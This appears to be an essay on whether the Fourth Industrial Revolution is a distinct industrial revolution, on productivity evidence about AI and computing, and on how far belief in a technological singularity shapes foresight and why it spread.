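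A new technology can depend on an older one and still bring its own industrial revolution. Edison's first power stations, which opened in London and New York in 1882, used steam engines to generate electricity, yet historians don't treat electrification as a late stage of the first industrial revolution. Deciding whether the Fourth Industrial Revolution is a separate one requires some account of what an industrial revolution is.

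### Moll's criteria

Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, has written one of the fullest accounts. He objects to the habit of treating "industrial revolution" as another name for a burst of invention. Most historians, he argues, reserve the term for a long and fundamental change in society as a whole, and he takes Britain between 1760 and 1850 as the model. From that case Moll derives five features that any industrial revolution must have:

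- a technological revolution, with many connected innovations;
- a change in the work itself, as when spinners moved from hand tools at home to machines in a factory;
- new relations between workers and employers, and new institutions to go with them;
- a change in communities and everyday life, especially through the growth of cities;
- a worldwide change in trade and power.

The fifth matters a good deal to him. The British cotton mills depended on enslaved labour in the Americas and on colonial markets in India, which an account of steam engines alone leaves out.

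Moll finds that the second revolution meets all five criteria. Its technologies included cheap steel, electric power and the internal combustion engine. The assembly line changed the nature of factory work, and one country after another legalised trade unions. He thinks the third revolution, which he dates from 1969, also meets them, but he finds nothing comparable since 2000 that goes beyond it.

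Schwab's definition is closer to this than Moll's tone suggests. Schwab too says that a revolution involves a profound change in economic systems and social structures, and he allows that it may take years to unfold. The two men mainly disagree about whether such a change is happening.

Moll's long view creates a difficulty for him. He quotes the historian Lilian Knowles, who wrote in 1922 that people speak of the Industrial Revolution "because when accomplished the change was fundamental". If so, nobody can judge whether a change is a revolution until it is complete. Moll published his judgment in March 2022, about 22 years after Schwab's starting date. In 1782, 22 years into the first industrial revolution, James Watt's engine for driving factory machinery was one year old. An observer applying the five criteria then would have found little evidence of new working-class institutions or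 factory cities, and might well have concluded that no revolution was under way. Schwab faces the same difficulty, because he announced in 2016 that a transformation was beginning when nobody had yet seen its results.

### The technologies one by one

Moll's other argument can already be assessed, because it concerns only the technologies. His first criterion for an industrial revolution is that there must be a technological one. To find out which technologies people associate with the Fourth Industrial Revolution, Moll surveyed more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles in 2020 and 2021. He then traced the origins of the technologies mentioned most often.

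| Technology | Early form that Moll identifies |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | A research field dating from the 1950s |
| Robotics | A digitally programmed industrial robot in a Connecticut foundry, 1961 |
| Machine learning | The Perceptron, an artificial neural network that learned patterns, 1957 |
| Internet of things (devices that exchange data without human help) | A drinks machine that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University could check from their desks, early 1980s |
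| Cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical processes) | The guidance system of the Apollo spacecraft, 1960s |
| Big data | Relational databases, 1970s |
| Blockchain | A proposal for a secure chain of time-stamped records, 1991 |

Moll also lists 3D printing among the technologies of the third revolution, and the American engineer Charles Hull applied for a patent on a 3D-printing process in 1984. Moll concludes that every item on the list developed gradually from something older. He accepts that some recent inventions, such as a prosthetic hand that responds to signals from the wearer's brain, are revolutionary in their own field, but he denies that they amount to a general technological revolution.

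Moll's history is useful, particularly against Schwab's more breathless passages, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. Every technology builds on earlier ones, and Moll himself says that nobody invented steel or discovered electricity during the second industrial revolution. That revolution came after 1865, when good steel became cheap and engineers learned to generate power on a large scale. By that standard, the relevant date is when neural networks became cheap and capable enough for ordinary people to use, not when the Perceptron was invented.

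Moll even argues for this standard in his 2022 paper. Following the historian David Edgerton, he says that how people use technologies over time matters more than when they were invented, and he repeats Edgerton's observation that steam power was more important in Britain in 1900 than in 1800. But in the 2023 article he relies mainly on dates of invention.

The article is also out of date. The journal accepted it in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, and the only chatbots it mentions are early ones from around 2000 and their descendants, the voice assistants on phones. It describes self-driving cars as unready for public roads, but Waymo's driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities. Moll could answer that both technologies have roots in the twentieth century, but he could say the same of any future invention, so tracing a technology's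 origins can't settle whether it belongs to a new revolution.

Moll's argument about the fusion of technologies is stronger. He shows that earlier industrial revolutions also combined many technologies, contrary to the claim by Tshilidzi Marwala, the leading South African advocate of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, that they rested on a single technology and only this one rests on many. In the cotton industry, the flying shuttle sped up weaving and so created a demand for faster spinning. Faster spinning required more raw cotton, which the American cotton gin supplied, and the resulting abundance of thread led to the power loom. Steam engines drove the machinery. In the United States between about 1880 and 1910, makers of locomotives, sewing machines, bicycles and early cars all needed tools that could cut hardened steel, and improvements made for one industry soon reached the others.

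So technologies normally converge in an industrial revolution, and Schwab can't use convergence to set the fourth apart from the others. A large convergence may nonetheless be under way now. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, could fairly count as a merger of the digital and the biological. Moll doesn't discuss it in his review, and Rifkin would presumably see it as more of what digital technology has always done.

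### Gordon and the productivity paradox

By economists' stricter test, a technology that transforms production should raise productivity, the amount people produce per hour worked. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) that computers had done so only briefly. By his figures, American productivity grew by about 2.3 percent a year between 1891 and 1972, which he attributes largely to the inventions of the second industrial revolution. Growth then slowed. Computers and the internet raised it to about 2.5 percent a year after 1996, but only until 2004.

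Gordon argues that electricity, the combustion engine and running water changed almost everything about daily life, and that many of those changes could happen only once. Travel, for example, went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet and has hardly become faster since. He asks readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002, including Facebook, or running water and indoor toilets. Most would keep the water and toilets. The comparison is a good corrective to the idea that no earlier period matched the present, but it only covers inventions that existed by 2012, so we can't use it to judge how important the next one will be.

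Schwab calls the productivity problem one of the great economic enigmas of the time. He cites American labour productivity growth of 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1983 and 2.6 percent from 2000 to 2007, but only 1.3 percent from 2007 to 2014. The slowdown is awkward for his argument because the revolution was supposedly gathering speed in those last seven years. He responds that official statistics may miss the value of services that are free or save time, such as hailing a taxi with an app, and that the largest gains may be still to come.

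### Why the gains might come late

History gives some support to the argument that the gains are still to come. Steam, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, which have uses in nearly every industry and keep improving for a long time, but tend to show up late in the statistics. American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electricity until about 1920, almost 40 years after Edison's first power stations. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in 1990. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor, which saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

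Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose 100 workers make 100 machines a week. The firm moves ten of them to retraining staff and redesigning jobs around AI, so output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity, because they count those ten workers' hours but not the know-how the firm is building. Later the ten return to production, and the 100 workers make 120 machines a week. Measured productivity then jumps by a third, although part of the gain is the return on an investment that nobody recorded. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

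The effect is real, but it seems too small to explain the weak productivity growth in the first decade and a half of Schwab's revolution. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that if the official figures had counted such investment in computers and software, American total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) would have been 11.3 percent higher at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017. That increase in the gap adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. Schwab reports that total factor productivity growth fell from 1.4 percent a year in 1995–2007 to 0.5 percent in 2007–2014, a drop of 0.9 points, or three times the adjustment. The adjustment also raises growth before 2004, so it explains even less of the slowdown than this comparison suggests.

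Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had earlier made a bolder case for patience in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). Schwab cites the book and thanks both men for inspiring his ideas on technology. Brynjolfsson and McAfee retell a story that Kurzweil had used, in which the inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. The first 32 squares take about 4 billion grains, the yield of a large field, but the whole board would take hundreds of years of present-day world harvests. The two men count doublings in computing from 1958, when American statisticians began to treat information technology as a separate kind of investment, and assume one every 18 months. Computing then enters the "second half of the chessboard" in 2006, and they expect its effects to become astonishing after that.

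The chessboard image conveys how large the later steps are, but the date when the second half begins depends on arbitrary choices. If computing power doubles every two years, that date is 2022. Unlike a chessboard, computing also has no fixed number of steps, and therefore no halfway point. The size of each step matters less than it seems to, because economists measure productivity growth in percentages. Every doubling is a 100 percent increase in computing power, and if the earlier ones did little for productivity, the story gives no reason to expect more from the next.

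### What the latest figures can show

Recent productivity figures are better than the ones Schwab had. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour productivity grew by about 2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, well above the 1.3 percent of 2007–2014 but below the postwar average. AI is unlikely to account for most of the improvement, because few firms were using it for most of that period. The pandemic also reshuffled workers and jobs, and its effects on productivity are hard to separate from those of technology.

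The Census Bureau's survey of American firms found about 18 percent using AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50 percent in early 2031. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it will reach 50 percent in the spring of 2029. Two readings are too few to judge which is more likely, but even the slower path would be faster than the electrification of factories. But the share measures how widely AI has spread, and gives little indication of how deeply it has changed work. Most firms are small, and a plumber who asks a chatbot to write an invoice counts as much as a bank that has automated half its back office.

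McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, comes closer to measuring the depth of adoption. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent. Gordon's readers will take this as a sign that the technology is less useful than its advocates think, but the J-curve also predicts it for firms that are still spending on reorganisation. Productivity can also rise while profits barely move, if every firm in an industry cuts its costs and competition passes the savings on to customers. The survey also relies on what respondents say about their own companies, and "any effect" could be tiny or very large.

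The disagreement between Gordon and Brynjolfsson cannot yet be settled with the available data. In 2020 they agreed to settle it with a $400 bet on whether American productivity growth would average more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Brynjolfsson bet that it would. Growth has averaged about 2 percent so far, which puts him slightly ahead, but a routine revision of the statistics could erase his lead.

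## How far the singularity view dominates foresight

Governments and companies did not wait for the productivity figures before planning around the Fourth Industrial Revolution. If the singularity is the dominant worldview in that planning, as commentators often say, the planners' documents and their answers to surveys should show it. But "dominant" could mean at least three things:

- Majority belief: most people in the debate expect a singularity.
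- Shared premises: most of them think that technology advances exponentially, that separate fields are converging and that nobody can stop the process, but they don't conclude that a singularity will follow.
- Agenda-setting: believers may be few, but everyone else has to explain where they stand on the singularity.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, nuclear war was the main concern of defence ministries for forty years, though most of the officials who planned for it presumably did not expect it to happen.

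### Belief outside the AI field

*Imagining the (Distant) Future of Work*, a Belgian study by Dries, Luyckx and Rogiers, is the most direct test of majority belief. They found seven competing narratives in 485 articles on the future of work published in the Belgian press from 2015 to 2021. They then asked 570 people, including technology experts, authors and journalists, labour-market experts, policymakers and engaged citizens, how far they believed each narrative, on a scale from 1 ("No, I can't see this happening") to 5 ("Yes, and much faster than we believe now").

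| Narrative | What it predicts | Articles (of 485) | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataism | Algorithms and mass data collection run political and social life | 276 | 2.98 |
| Exterminism | The rich hoard resources on a ruined planet and let everyone else perish | 235 | 3.63 |
| Re/upskilling | Workers retrain throughout their lives | 220 | 4.16 |
| Augmentation | People and computers work together and do better for it | 175 | 4.04 |
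| Singularity | AI grows exponentially, surpasses human intelligence and passes a point of no return | 171 | 1.99 |
| Job destruction | Automation causes mass unemployment | 107 | 2.77 |
| Work deintensification | People need to work far less, perhaps with a basic income | 61 | 2.64 |

The singularity came last by a wide margin. Few respondents gave it a score far from 2, which stood for "Maybe, in the very distant future". The standard deviation was 0.64, so a respondent who expected a singularity in the near future (a score of 4) would have been about three standard deviations above the average. Respondents put "the distant future" an average of 78 years away. A few very large answers must have inflated that figure, but Kurzweil's date of 2045 was then only about 24 years away.

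Technology experts were the most inclined to believe in the singularity, with an average score of 2.17, and policymakers the least, with 1.84. Dries and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any of the groups, but the gap between these two is about half a standard deviation, so a larger sample might have shown that it was real. Even the technology experts' average was only slightly above "maybe".

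The scale mixes probability with timing, so someone who thinks a singularity unlikely, but expects it soon if it comes at all, has no answer to choose. The wording may also have lowered the score. BI Norwegian Business School's *So you think you can predict the future of work?* (2021), an article about the same survey, lists "Singularity/robocalypse" among the team's scenarios and classes it as dystopian. Kurzweil's admirers don't expect a dystopia, and some respondents may have been rejecting a robot apocalypse rather than superhuman intelligence. The survey also covered only Belgium, a small country, and the team had finished it by June 2021, seventeen months before the release of ChatGPT. The result is therefore strong evidence against majority belief in the years when the Fourth Industrial Revolution was most in fashion, but much weaker evidence against it today.

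### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers take the idea more seriously. In late 2023 the group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. That is close to Kurzweil's date of 2045, though he was predicting much more.

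Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116. Because occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The forecast for tasks also moved 13 years closer in a single year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would say in 2026.

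AI Impacts asked separately about an intelligence explosion, which neither question covers. It described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technical progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Just over half of those who answered gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third called it likely, so the typical respondent was undecided. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and those interested in such questions may have been more willing to reply.

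The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics, in a March 2025 report. Of these, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics often quote this figure, but the question was about a method, and a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to produce AGI within ten years. Because the figure gives no date, it cannot confirm or contradict the 2047 forecast.

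Even among AI specialists there was no settled majority for a singularity, though far more people took it seriously than in the Belgian sample.

### The premises in government strategies

The case for shared premises is stronger. In *Repudiating the Fourth Industrial Revolution Discourse*, Trauth-Goik analysed the language of high-level strategies from national governments and intergovernmental bodies. The vision he describes behind the Fourth Industrial Revolution includes two of the three premises, exponential change and convergence, with discoveries and their applications arriving together in the physical, digital and biological spheres.

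Trauth-Goik's main complaint is that the strategies serve business, concentrating on how firms can adapt to new technology and paying less attention to how society can. He would rather start from people's dependence on one another and from an ethics of care. His finding also bears on the third premise, inevitability, because a strategy for adapting to a change usually assumes the change will happen. But a ministry can write "exponential" in a foreword and still fund an ordinary apprenticeship scheme, so this kind of analysis of how officials write can't establish what they believe or how they spend money.

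The African Union has embraced Schwab's Fourth Industrial Revolution as a "watershed moment for Africa's development". It hopes to leapfrog into the digital era, compete better in world markets and create new kinds of employment. The hope for employment suggests that the Union was not thinking of the singularity, since officials who expected machines to outdo people at every intellectual task would probably not list jobs among the benefits.

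Several critics think the idea of the Fourth Industrial Revolution itself dominates these discussions. Moll calls Schwab's account of it "hegemonic", and Trauth-Goik writes that high-level discussions of the future have come to revolve around it. Technology and Society's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Will Not Bring the Future We Want* (2021) criticises the term for suggesting progress and novelty "without committing to specifics". This vagueness helps to explain how so many institutions could adopt the idea, since people who agree on very little can all use the term, even if they have no opinion about superhuman machines.

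Shared premises are weak evidence that the singularity view dominates, because people can share a premise without sharing a worldview. Engineers spoke of exponential progress in computer chips from the 1960s, decades before Kurzweil's book, so a civil servant who uses the word "exponential" may have picked it up from them.

The Belgian survey allows a rough check of whether the singularity and the more cheerful stories about the Fourth Industrial Revolution grew from the same assumptions. If they did, people who believed one should tend to believe the other. Belief in the singularity had a correlation of 0.30 with belief in lifelong retraining, so either accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in the other. Its correlation with belief in augmentation, the story that technology experts like best, was 0.08, which is close to zero. The strongest correlation, 0.43, was with Dataism,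 the expectation that algorithms will run society.

### Singapore's conference on "Society 4.0"

A government exercise on the Fourth Industrial Revolution is a good place to look for a hidden assumption about the singularity. In July 2019, the Centre for Strategic Futures, part of Singapore's Prime Minister's Office, held a two-day conference on "Society 4.0", the society that the Fourth Industrial Revolution would produce. Its *Foresight Conference 2019 Report* (2019) records participants' views without their names because they spoke under the Chatham House rule.

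The organisers took over Schwab's description of technologies that fuse the physical, digital and biological worlds. They expected the effects to be at least as disruptive as those of the first industrial revolution. The participants began by arguing about whether any of this was unprecedented. One called the term "dangerous framing", because it implies that the whole world is going through the same shift when some regions have not yet had the first industrial revolution. Another suspected that the real revolution was in communications. A third thought the change was both new and old, because people who first used writing to extend their memories were already "hacking themselves", but the modern methods are faster and companies own them.

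They agreed more readily about acceleration, but they meant that technology was speeding up while government was not, and that people felt more harried than their grandparents despite having more leisure. This differs from the acceleration in Kurzweil's curve. They discussed remedies such as sabbaticals, parental leave, meditation retreats and social media that deliberately slows its users down, which are sensible responses to a hectic life but not preparation for an intelligence explosion.

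One participant argued that Moore's law was not inevitable and came true because everyone in the industry was committed to making it happen. Kurzweil's forecasts rest on treating such trends as close to a law of nature, so this argument directly challenged the reasoning behind the singularity, even if the participant was only thinking about business cycles.

Participants mentioned AI several times in the recorded discussions, but not a singularity. They expected AI to help novelists and free up leisure time, and wondered whether it might one day count as an agent. They also predicted that people would come to value whatever AI could not automate, such as human feeling. That prediction assumes AI will have limits, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. The closest anyone came to the singularity was to suggest that forecasters interested in AI's long-term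 effects should study the evolution of human intelligence rather than recent scandals.

This exercise did not assume a singularity. It adopted the premise of convergence, qualified the premise of exponential pace, and included an objection to the premise of inevitability. It is only one case, and it favoured pluralism because the organisers had invited philosophers and game designers as well as policymakers in order to get disagreement. A ministry writing an industrial strategy would probably have questioned Schwab less.

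### Whether the singularity sets the agenda

*Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) makes the fullest argument that the singularity can dominate public discussion even though few people accept it. Goode, a media scholar at the University of Auckland, examined science-fiction films, much-publicised events such as the victory of DeepMind's program over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and writing about the singularity. He calls the singularity an "animating myth", a story that shapes people's hopes and fears whether or not it is true.

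Goode's main evidence is that optimists and pessimists both treat the arrival of superintelligence as a fact to prepare for. Kurzweil and the physicist Michio Kaku look forward to merging with machines, while Bostrom and Musk fear that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Goode thinks this shared assumption draws attention and money away from other problems, and he cites Kurzweil's remark that there is "plenty of time" to deal with climate change. He thinks it also narrows the discussion of AI itself. People who are wondering whether machines will save or exterminate the species are less likely to ask who owns the algorithms already in use, or why some of them discriminate by race. Because the story is about "humans" in general, people rarely ask which humans will benefit.

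Goode chose his examples himself, so they can't show how much attention the singularity receives. The Belgian articles can show this for one country's newspapers. Dataism, which covers privacy, dependence on algorithms and the power of a technical elite, appeared in 276 articles, and the singularity in 171. These are much the same questions that Goode says the singularity crowds out, yet Belgian newspapers gave plenty of space to both. Goode was mostly discussing English-language films and viral videos, where a robot doing a backflip attracts attention more easily than a discussion of data protection.

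Other details of the Belgian study support him. The singularity appeared in more articles than mass unemployment did, although respondents thought mass unemployment more credible. Technology experts were the main voices in 82 of the 171 articles, and policymakers in only six. The 171 also include articles that dismiss the singularity. In one of them, Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who advised the European Commission on AI, says that a superior human-like intelligence is a matter for the distant future, if it is possible at all. He has to address the idea before he can turn to his own concern, which is who should answer for the damage when an automated system goes wrong.

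But Dries and colleagues also concluded that the other narratives branched off from job destruction. Most of the argument started from a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which journalists reduced to the headline that 47 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation. Labour-market experts responded with retraining, and technology experts with augmentation. Authors and journalists accepted the estimate and predicted something worse. Job destruction appeared in only 107 articles and scored below the midpoint for belief, so a narrative can be central to a debate without being especially common or widely believed. The singularity was not central to this debate, but a study of the future of work is bound to find a lot of argument about jobs, and one on the future of science might have found a different central narrative.

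### Which groups hold the view

The claim that the singularity dominates foresight fits academic futurists least well, because they are trained to consider several futures at once. One of the field's standard methods, which Jim Dator developed at the University of Hawaii, sorts images of the future into continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. The singularity falls under transformation, which also includes spiritual and social change.

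McAllum (2018), in *All Revolutions Are Equal; But Some Are More Equal Than Others*, goes further and criticises the "obsession with technological revolution" as a distraction. He distinguishes six kinds of revolution:

- events, such as the overthrow of a regime;
- technological revolutions, in which the way people use an invention matters more than the invention;
- epistemological revolutions, which change what counts as knowledge;
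- social revolutions, such as the move to farming;
- biophysical revolutions, above all the present damage to the climate and to living systems;
- ontological revolutions, in which communities build ways of life that do not rest on individualism or economic growth.

He thinks the biophysical revolution should worry people most, because humans caused it and cannot control it. He also uses his scheme to settle the dispute over how to number the revolutions. Schwab's fourth revolution is technological and Rifkin's third is mainly social, so in his view the fourth does not replace the third.

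McAllum's essay argues for what foresight ought to be, and one essay can't establish what most futurists think, though his irritation suggests he felt outnumbered. He concedes that futurists are not alone in studying the future, and perhaps never were, and that economists, sociologists and technology pundits now do much of the speculating. He also defines his own position against a technological story that other people tell, which is some evidence that they set the agenda. However, the story he attacks by name is Schwab's, not Kurzweil's.

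The evidence shows little more than that policy bodies share some premises with the singularity view. Their strategies use the language of exponential change and convergence, but the Belgian policymakers gave the singularity a lower score than any other group did, and the Singapore participants never raised it. All of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and officials who ignored superintelligence in 2019 may well be paying attention to it now.

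The singularity view is most likely to be held by a majority in the AI laboratories, given the announcements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis. But company heads are not a representative sample of their staff, and Altman seems to mean only that technological progress is accelerating. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, rejects the idea that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence. The 2023 survey found AI researchers in general almost evenly split on the feedback loop.

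"Dominant worldview" is therefore too strong for the Fourth Industrial Revolution debate as a whole. It may be accurate for the leaders of a few AI companies, who make up a small part of that debate but get a very large share of the publicity.

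## Why the singularity story spread

The singularity gets far more attention than the number of people who believe in it would suggest, and both its critics and its advocates have offered explanations. Some of the proposed causes, such as comfort or profit, have no bearing on whether the forecast is right, because a belief people hold for those reasons may still be true. Finding such a cause weakens only the argument that so many clever people would not repeat the forecast without good evidence.

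### A curve with a date on it

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals is more useful to a planner than the statement that computers will change everything, because the planner can estimate when it will reach a given level. Kurzweil reached 2045 in roughly this way. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) gives figures for a more recent curve, METR's estimate of the length of software task that AI systems can complete half the time. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. If it stood at twelve hours in early 2026, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the middle of 2028 by doubling every four months, or in the middle of 2030 by doubling every seven, and both dates fit into a five-year plan.

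Forecasters who extend a curve also don't have to explain how the singularity would happen. *Making AI Inevitable*, by Fisher and Severini (2025), who study politics at Georgetown University, quotes a 1983 article in which Vinge wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". The title of Altman's 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, extends the trend in one product to technical progress in general. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's AI division, distances himself from the singularity movement in *The Coming Wave* (2023). But Fisher and Severini find that his book also goes from exponential growth in computer hardware to exponential growth in technology as a whole.

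There is good evidence that writers relied on the curve, but much less that it persuaded anyone else. Henry Adams does not fit this explanation well. In 1904 Adams, an American historian, derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. Five years later he extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He had a curve and a date more than seventy years before Vinge, yet Fisher and Severini say that most accounts of the singularity movement leave him out. The Belgian policymakers could also have read Kurzweil's date, but few of them believed in the singularity.

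Moore's law had an advantage over Adams's coal example because the public could see it keep coming true. According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson called a figure from Moore's original article "the most important graph in human history".

### Forecasts that organise the work

The graph's predictions kept coming true partly because people worked to meet them. Gordon Moore first wrote his forecast as an internal document at the chipmaker Fairchild, to encourage customers to design the most advanced chips into their new computers. He published it in April 1965, predicting that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975, by then at Intel, he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

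A forecast such as Moore's law can help to fulfil itself in the chip industry because no company can make a new generation of chips alone. Smaller transistors need new lenses, chemicals and test equipment from different firms. Each firm needs to know when the others will be ready. A lens maker, for example, would tie up money without return by being ready two years early and lose customers by being two years late. Intel depended on its suppliers in this way, and Moore and his colleagues promoted the law throughout the industry.

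From 1992 the American semiconductor industry set out the schedule in a roadmap. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes the roadmap as the work of hundreds of scientists and engineers from universities, companies and government, who identified the technologies that chipmakers would need over the next 15 years. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the international version continued until 2016. Moore also acted on the forecast. The historian David Brock writes in *Is This Really the Anniversary of Moore's Law?* that Moore saw an advantage in investing continuously in manufacturing technology, and that thousands of others in the industry eventually did the same.

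This is the best documented cause, since the industry published its plans. It is less clear how much of the trend those plans explain. Wally Rhines, a former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, thinks the trend would have happened anyway. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes his argument that Moore's law is one case of the learning curve, in which the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. The cost of an electronic switch was already falling this way when engineers used vacuum tubes, before Moore made his prediction.

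Rhines may be right about the curve, but it relates cost to the number of switches made, not to time. An industry that expects a new generation every two years will build its factories sooner, make more switches and move down the curve faster. The forecast could therefore have set the speed even if it had no effect on the curve's shape. But belief alone was not enough to sustain the pace Moore first predicted. In 1975 he revised his forecast from doubling every year to doubling every two years, which over ten years reduces the growth in the number of components from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

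*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) traces how the law "evolved into a self-fulfilling prophecy". Mollick quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that people treat the trend as a natural trajectory and think social scientists should study only its effects, not its causes. This mistake helps the singularity story a good deal, because outsiders who don't know about the roadmaps see technology advancing by itself when in fact thousands of engineers struggled to keep to a schedule.

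Fisher and Severini think that belief in AGI fulfils itself in a similar way. In 1993 Vinge argued that the rewards of building superhuman machines first would be so great that people would stop at nothing to get them. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. This is plausible but conjecture, and the comparison with chips is limited. A lens maker could learn from the roadmap what to build and when, whereas belief in AGI gives a company a reason to spend money but doesn't show its engineers what to build. People have believed in fusion power enough to fund some seventy years of research, which has yet to produce a commercial power station.

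### Institutions that carried it

Kurzweil helped to found Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley to prepare future leaders for accelerating change. Its website used the word "exponential" at least twelve times, according to an essay on futurists in Boston Review, which gives the university's motto as "Be Exponential". The university clearly wanted to spread the idea of the singularity, but this doesn't tell us how many of its students were convinced, or how many already believed it when they arrived.

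The essay, written by a futurist, sorts futurists by whether they believe in a singularity and whether they worry about the future. Google, IBM, Ford and the US Department of Defense employ futurists. Those who make a living from cheerful talks to business audiences mostly don't mention the singularity. One of them, who worked for the credit card company Capital One, told a conference that her job was to focus on "positive futures" so that the company could make them happen. The author admits that the classification is unscientific. If it is roughly right, companies were paying for optimism about technology that didn't involve the singularity.

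Consultancies have a motive to pass on the exponential premise, since a client who fears sudden change will pay for advice about it. But that motive is most of the evidence against them. A stronger case would require tracing the idea through their reports, as Pfeiffer traced "Industrie 4.0" through German texts.

The role of the World Economic Forum is much better documented. In a paper subtitled *A New Ideology*, Moll reduces the Forum's account of the Fourth Industrial Revolution to a recipe. A speaker lists between seven and fifteen technologies, mostly digital, and calls them new even if they are not. The speaker then claims that they are converging as never before and will transform every part of life. Finally, the speaker appeals to the earlier industrial revolutions, naming one or two inventions for each, such as the steam engine for the first. Moll finds the claim about convergence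 in Schwab's book, in a report by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and in Marwala's writing. He thinks the leaders who went to Davos in 2016 took the recipe home.

The repetition is good evidence that writers copied one another or a common source, because they would be unlikely to keep producing the same list in the same order independently. But they were copying Schwab's account of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which does not require superhuman machines. The Forum directly spread the premises of exponential change and convergence, but it spread the singularity story only indirectly.

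Fears about advanced AI reached governments more directly. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warning and proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the warning as the view of experts in general, when experts were deeply divided.

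They also blame universities for neglecting the subject. Historians and social scientists had shown little interest in technological change over very long periods, so enthusiasts developed their own vocabulary and methods with little academic criticism. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that the vast majority of his colleagues were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's kind of rhetoric, but most of them seem to have ignored it rather than argued with it. The neglect was not complete, since Kurzweil's critics had been publishing in the academic journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* since the early 2000s. Nobody can say whether more criticism would have slowed the idea's spread or given it more publicity.

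### Whom it serves

Moll says that the Forum spread the idea of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and he argues that the idea is an ideology, meaning a set of mostly unspoken beliefs that make a social order seem natural. In his view, the digital economy that grew from the 1970s is in trouble. Secure jobs are disappearing, inequality is growing, and the crash of 2008 damaged trust in free markets. He thinks that announcing an exciting new economy serves the people at the top better than proposing to repair this one. People who accept the announcement expect technology to change society, and think less about what they could achieve through politics.

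Moll's best evidence concerns jobs. In 2018 the Forum predicted that changes in the division of work between people and machines would destroy 75 million jobs and create 133 million, a net gain of 58 million. Moll found in the appendices of the Forum's reports that its researchers had asked senior managers about future employment in their own companies and then generalised from the answers. This is a serious flaw, because a manager in a large firm can't speak for street traders or for the staff of a competitor that is about to go bankrupt.

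Moll also compares the forecast with figures from the International Labour Organization, which counted more than 201 million unemployed people in 2017 and about 2 billion in informal work by 2019. This comparison is weaker because the figures stop at 2019, while the Forum's forecast was for 2022. Moll acknowledges that Schwab's book and the Forum's first jobs report, both from 2016, were more careful.

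Moll's theory is difficult to test. He borrows the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's distinction between intellectuals who serve the ruling class deliberately and those who serve it while believing they are independent. Cynical advocates of the Fourth Industrial Revolution fit the first description and sincere ones fit the second, so no evidence about their motives could count against the theory. Moll makes a fair case that the idea suits powerful people, but this doesn't show that it spread for that reason. Pfeiffer's evidence on that question is stronger for Germany, because she could connect the slogan with particular people and with the crisis of 2009.

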